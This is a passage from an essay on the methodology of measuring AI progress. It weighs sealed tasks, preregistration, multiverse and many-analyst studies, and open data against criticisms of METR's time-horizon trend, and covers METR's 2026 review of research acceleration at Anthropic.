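Sealed tasks also slow the response to a surprising model. On the six-month schedule described earlier, a model released in January would have no result on sealed tasks until at least July. A developer or government deciding what safeguards the model needs can't wait that long. The group should therefore test important models immediately on older tasks, label those results provisional, and keep them out of the main trend. Running two tests costs more, and the provisional number may get most of the attention.

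Secrecy also delays outside criticism. The contributor to METR's suite had to know the task to spot that the times for its easy and hard versions were swapped. If the tasks were sealed, outsiders would find such mistakes only after the group had published its results. ErnestScribbler, who requested METR's unpublished data on human times, faced a milder version of this problem.

The group could recover some of this openness by publishing a random tenth of the tasks when it seals the rest. With 60 tasks, losing six would widen the error bars by only about 5%. Outside reviewers could also check the sealed tasks under a confidentiality agreement, but readers would have to trust the reviewers.

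Finally, high costs limit who can take part. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, many academics in 2024 were shocked that GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, had cost about a hundred thousand dollars. The budget above is at least 20 times larger. If readers trusted only trends based on sealed long tasks, they would depend on a few well-funded organizations, some of which might need money from the AI developers they measure. Outsiders can still register plans for reanalyzing published data, which requires little more than their time.

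### METR's reasons for small and changing suites

The METR author wrote that the team had made "the fewest tasks we could to get acceptable error bars" because good tasks are expensive. The author also acknowledged that time horizons are easy to interpret but need a lot of data. METR's reasons for the January changes were also practical. Some tasks were faulty, new models were stronger, and old models were hard to rerun.

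These are good reasons for having few tasks and for changing them. If METR had frozen its suite in March 2025, it would be of little use for measuring today's best models. But the cost of tasks doesn't explain why METR updated the suite without a strict selection rule. Staff could have written one in a few days, before seeing how the new tasks changed the trend, and still been free to add and repair tasks. They could also have published the list of models to run again, with reasons for each omission, before running them.

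### What a group could do with different budgets

| Resources | What the group could do | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| One day, two people: about $1,600 | Register the headline number, time window, success rate and treatment of cheating for future models; publish hashes of the current code and tasks | Detailed rules for unusual cases, and tasks chosen before staff saw any results |
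| One month, three people: about $48,000 | Write the full plan, including rules for eligible models and task changes; freeze the code and test it on simulated data | New sealed tasks and measured times for long tasks |
| Outside funding: about $2.1 million to $3.4 million per set | Write and seal a new set, time people on its long tasks, and test eight models | Certainty that the set will still be hard enough when it opens |

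A few hundred thousand dollars is too little to pay for a full set of held-out tasks. A group with that budget should probably start by measuring how long people take to complete a random sample of its existing long tasks. That would improve the estimates for the strongest models even if the group never held out a task.

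## What commitments cannot settle, and the alternatives to them

A group could spend the full $3.4 million on a registered plan and sealed tasks and still measure the wrong kind of work. Suppose horizons double every four months on programming tasks that a computer can score, but every eight months on the messier projects that companies pay for. After two years, horizons would have grown 64-fold on the programming tasks and 8-fold on the messier projects. A group that registered only the programming tasks would follow its plan perfectly and report a four-month doubling time every year. Readers who wanted to know about the messier projects would trust that figure more because of the group's commitments, even though it doesn't apply to those projects.

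### Whether the tasks resemble real work

In Transformer, Nathan Witkin makes this objection to METR's series. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, which are ways real work is harder, such as leaving less room for single mistakes. On the messier half of the tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

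That figure describes the level of performance in early 2025. Kwa and colleagues also found no sign that models were improving more slowly on the messier tasks. Later METR work found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons.

Automatic scoring is a harder problem because developers train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score, so any task METR can score automatically resembles the tasks used in training. In a post for METR, Thomas Kwa acknowledges that METR would need scorable tasks more realistic than the developers' to avoid overestimating real-world performance. Epoch AI likewise warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

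Kwa also mentions a case where the method may not work at all. OpenAI built a test called SWE-Lancer from paid freelance software jobs and found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. If longer jobs are no harder for a model, its success curve is flat and it has no meaningful time horizon. Kwa doesn't know why SWE-Lancer gave this result.

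Witkin's other main criticism is of METR's human completion times. METR recruited most of the people it timed through its staff's professional networks, and the original suite had only about three successful attempts per task. METR paid by the hour, and only the fastest person on each task received the bonus for speed. Witkin argues that specialists would finish the long tasks much faster but the short ones only slightly faster. If so, METR's times exaggerate the difference between short and long tasks, and the true doubling time is longer.

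METR gave Transformer no comment before publication, but Kwa answers a similar criticism by arguing that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with task length should not change the doubling time much. To check this roughly, suppose the recorded times are correct for the shortest tasks and five times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between. The corrected doubling time would then be 8.5 months rather than the measured 7, or 10.2 months if the longest times are 18 times too long.

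The factors of 5 and 18 come from METR's comparison of contractors with the staff who maintained its code. They are probably too large for this purpose, because METR defines its horizons by how long tasks take a newcomer. But Kwa reports a related concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that a consistent error in the estimated times for long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

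Some of Witkin's evidence would make progress look slower than it is. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this overhead takes five minutes on every task, a recorded horizon of 10 minutes represents 5 minutes of work and one of 300 minutes represents 295, so a recorded 30-fold increase is actually a 59-fold increase.

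Witkin concludes that people should discard the graph. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that the horizons may not carry over to ordinary jobs and the doubling time could be moderately wrong. A reader replying to Witkin suggested turning the criticisms into predictions, and a registered plan would suit that well. METR could pay specialists to repeat 20 randomly chosen tasks, after Witkin and METR had each registered how much less time they expected the long ones to take.

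### Whether AI capability has a natural scale

Gregory Lewis raises a more basic doubt in *General capability* (2026), arguing that no existing measure is an interval scale, on which each additional unit represents the same increase in what is being measured. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, but a mathematics exam is not, since going from 4 to 6 out of 10 may take much more or much less improvement than going from 6 to 8.

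Epoch's index rises in a fairly straight line, while METR's time horizon curves steeply upward. Lewis argues the two charts show essentially the same progress on different scales. On METR's suite, the horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 percentage points of tasks solved, so steady gains in score produce exponential growth in the horizon. Lewis suggests this happens because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them.

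Treating the horizon itself as a measure of capability also has strange consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. By that measure, Opus 4.6 would be a larger advance over Opus 4.5 than Opus 4.5 was over having no AI at all.

Lewis uses the same reasoning to question the acceleration that both METR's and Epoch's data show in 2024. Suppose models' success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%. Their success rate on tasks that need 20 such steps in a row then rises from 0.9²⁰ = 12% to 0.95²⁰ = 36%. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and scores began rising faster at about the point where models had solved the short set. The trend could have bent upward there even if models had improved at a steady pace.

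Epoch's index may have a similar problem. Benchmarks released from 2024 onward separate models about 1.5 times more sharply than older ones, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that new models had been trained to do. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if progress had really sped up and the index had measured it correctly. Still, METR and Epoch may not have confirmed the acceleration independently.

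A doubling time is still meaningful despite these arguments. Human time has a true zero and fixed units, so "the horizon doubled in four months" is a definite claim about a set of tasks, unlike "AI became twice as capable." A group could avoid confusing the two claims by registering its headline in advance, with a blank for the number.

Registering a claim in advance can't settle whether progress on an index has sped up, because the answer depends on the scale. Suppose an index rises from 10 to 20 in one year and from 20 to 40 in the next. Measured in points, progress was twice as fast in the second year. If each doubling counts as the same improvement, the pace didn't change. A plan can commit a group to one scale, but it can't show that the scale is right. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option because people care about them directly, though many things besides AI affect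 employment and revenue.

### Benchmarks and companies' internal records

A dispute in November 2026 concerned whether benchmark results are relevant to real research work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside the companies. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models on September 1, Naam's benchmark-based figure was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

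The 26.7-hour figure comes from an extrapolation that converts scores on Epoch's index into time horizons, not from a METR measurement, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But METR's own measurements also suggest a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February, already more than five times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

The two kinds of horizon are also based on different populations of tasks. METR writes self-contained tasks with clear success criteria. Inside a company, researchers decide what to hand to an agent, and some of those tasks may be vague or impossible. METR says that its tasks are "cleaner" than real paid work and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work. Kwa adds that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

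Levels can differ greatly while growth rates are similar. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That increase implies that the horizon doubled every 4.6 months if the success curve has a slope of 1, or every 2.8 months if the slope is 0.6, as in METR's fit for Opus 4.6. Naam finds much slower growth in OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since researchers probably hand over different work as they learn what agents can do.

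Registering an analysis of METR's existing tasks cannot settle whether the trend on those tasks holds for real work. A group would have to compare its trend with records of real work, and it could register that comparison. For example, it might predict that time horizons on a random sample of a partner company's tasks will double at the same rate as those on its own suite.

Surveys could add evidence. In a May 2026 post about a survey of AI use, METR (2026) describes benchmarks as standardized and highly replicable but open to doubts about whether they reflect the real world. It suggests surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than individual staff, and carefully defining what the survey measures. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the open-ended tasks in METR's November suite but thought the field needed much more work of this kind.

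### Objections to preregistration itself

Some critics doubt that preregistration improves research, even when the measurements are sound. Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues argued in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistics and a theory. In their view, registering a prediction doesn't make it a good test of a vague theory, and it adds little when the theory is precise, because a precise theory already limits what researchers can predict.

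The first part of this argument applies well to AI trends, because no established theory explains why horizons should grow exponentially or for how long. Kwa sees a good argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, since an AI that could do any human work would have an infinite horizon. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing how quickly growth speeds up can move the predicted date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Registering a straight line gives no reason to trust it 20 years ahead.

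*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) disputes that using data to choose an analysis always makes the result invalid. Statisticians can often allow for the choice in their calculations, so a result can be valid without preregistration. Preregistration also can't fix an invalid method. METR's series illustrates both points. Barry's comparison of success curves was sound even though the results were already known, and registering METR's program would not have removed its regularization mistake.

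Daniel Lakens gave a more modest defense of preregistration in *The value of preregistration for psychological science* (2019). He argued that its purpose is to let readers judge how severely researchers tested a claim. A test is severe if the claim would probably fail it if the claim were false.

Suppose a group claims that the doubling time is below five months. The claim is false, but any single analysis has a 10% chance of supporting it by luck. If the group can pick the best of three independent analyses, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Analyses of three different time windows would share data, so the chance would fall between 10% and 27%. The published analysis could look the same whether the group fixed it beforehand or picked it from three, but a dated plan lets readers tell which happened.

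This only partly answers Szollosi and Devezer. Readers can use a plan to see whether a test was strong or weak, but they still need other reasons to believe that the test was relevant and the method correct.

### Reporting every reasonable analysis

A group can run all the reasonable analyses and publish every result, instead of choosing one analysis in advance. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) called this a multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) developed a related method in *Specification curve analysis*. They sort the estimates from smallest to largest, show which choices produced each one, and test whether the whole set could have arisen by chance.

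One of their examples was a study claiming that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. Of the 1,728 reasonable ways they found to analyze the data, only 37 gave a statistically significant result. Readers who saw only the original analysis could not have known how unusual its result was.

METR's January release contains a small multiverse, with six doubling times from two task suites and three starting dates. Their median, 148 days, isn't a best estimate, because it depends on which options the analyst includes. Adding a starting date for every month of 2023 would pull the median toward the 2023 results. The analyses also answer different questions, since the pace since 2019 may actually differ from the pace since 2024. A multiverse is more useful for showing which choices matter most, such as the starting date in METR's case.

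For old data, a multiverse analysis is often better than a preregistered plan, since a group that already knows all six results gains little by registering one of them. For new data, the two work well together because the group can register a primary analysis along with a list of alternatives, and then can't add or remove alternatives to make the primary result look typical.

### Giving the same data to many analysts

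The group that writes the list may still overlook options that other people would choose. In a many-analyst study, independent teams receive the same data and question, and each decides how to answer it.

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios for darker-skinned relative to lighter-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Neither the analysts' expertise and prior beliefs nor their peers' ratings of the quality of their work readily explained the differences.

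In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave brain scans of 108 people to 70 teams and asked each team to test nine hypotheses. No two teams processed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported an effect, and for three others only about 6% did. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did, so a reader's conclusion would have depended heavily on which team's paper they saw.

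Studies in which many people independently analyze the same data take months to organize, but AI agents could greatly reduce the effort. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents do this kind of analysis. The agents' conclusions varied widely, as human analysts' conclusions have, and changing the underlying model or the kind of analyst the agents were told to be shifted the results. A group using AI analysts would therefore need to register the models and instructions in advance. Otherwise, it could reword the instructions until the typical answer suited it. Agents built on the same model may also share blind spots that a varied group of people would not.

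METR could run such a study on its January data, preferably hiding model names and release dates until each team had chosen a success curve. The study would show how far experts disagree about the analysis, but not whether METR had chosen good tasks, since every team would use the same ones.

### What outsiders can do with open data

Outsiders can already do much of this, because METR publishes its analysis code and raw results. Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, used the public record of individual runs to build a model that allows for errors in the human task times. A trend with a bend in early 2024 fitted slightly better than a straight line, and its slope after the bend was more than seven times steeper. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win". Assuming larger errors in experts' time estimates made little difference.

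Open data have an advantage over a registered plan because critics can try ideas that METR never considered. If METR had registered its original method and published only the result, Nguyen and Fithian could not have fitted their more flexible curve.

Outsiders who reanalyze METR's data rely on its tasks, human completion times and choice of models. They can drop a task, but they can't test a withdrawn model on a new one. When several reanalyses agree, they confirm METR's arithmetic and show that the trend doesn't depend much on the statistical method, but they don't provide independent evidence about other kinds of work.

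Keeping tasks private also limits what outsiders can check. Witkin tried to work out how many of METR's original tasks a model might have seen in training, but could match only 35 of the 46 families of longer tasks to their descriptions. Eleven of the 35 had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Publishing all the tasks would have made the count easy, but it would also have exposed them to developers.

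Critics also have researcher degrees of freedom. An outsider who dislikes a fast trend can try ten subsets of METR's data and publish only the one with the slowest trend. Critics should also register their plans for analyzing new data, or report every analysis they tried.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Open data can't help when the evidence belongs to a company that won't release it. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 people and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations,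 though AI companies give it access and free tokens.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 times, which would be almost no speed-up, to 2.9 times.

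The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7 times, and adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

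METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the full report, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Under the agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Anthropic said it redacted most of the key evidence because the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers can examine the index but have to trust METR's judgment for much of the rest.

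A related dispute shows how much can depend on a small difference near a threshold. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A preregistered rule could have settled whether an estimate of 1.97, with wide uncertainty, counts as reaching 2.

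METR could have filed a plan with a third party on August 11, the day before its staff began work. The plan could have named the main measure, the two periods to compare, the models to include and the evidence METR meant to request. Readers could have checked whether METR chose October 2025 as the dividing line before seeing the scores. They could also have seen whether METR had always meant the index to be the main measure, or whether it became prominent because Anthropic allowed METR to publish it.

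An independent list of planned analyses would also let readers see which ones were missing. Partway through the work, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed this, but with such a list, readers could have seen that the check was missing even if METR had not mentioned it.

The plan could not have revealed the redacted evidence or shown how to interpret it. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. METR also could not have planned every analysis before seeing what data Anthropic held, so it would have needed to register its plan in stages, adding a dated section each time it received new data and before looking at the results.

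A sealed copy of the full report would help more with the missing evidence. METR could publish a hash of the unredacted version and leave the file with a custodian who agrees to release it in, say, two years, when the details would be less useful to competitors. Until then, a second evaluator could read it under a confidentiality agreement and publish an independent judgment. Anthropic would have to consent to both. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the company instead, which would not require its consent.

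### Matching remedies to doubts

| Doubt | Remedy that addresses it best | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Task choice | A written selection rule and random sampling from a defined population of tasks | Whether that population is the right one |
| Curve | A multiverse or many-analyst study on open data, with one curve registered for new models | Which curve holds beyond the data |
| Time window | A registered window for future models, and results for every reasonable window on old ones | Whether the pace will stay the same |
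| Leakage | New sealed tasks, used once | Training on similar tasks |
| Selective reporting | A registered plan and eligible-model rule, lodged with a third party if the data are confidential | Analyses tried before registration, and evidence a company withholds |
| Relevance to real work | Comparison with records of real projects, expert judgment and surveys | Whether companies will share representative records |
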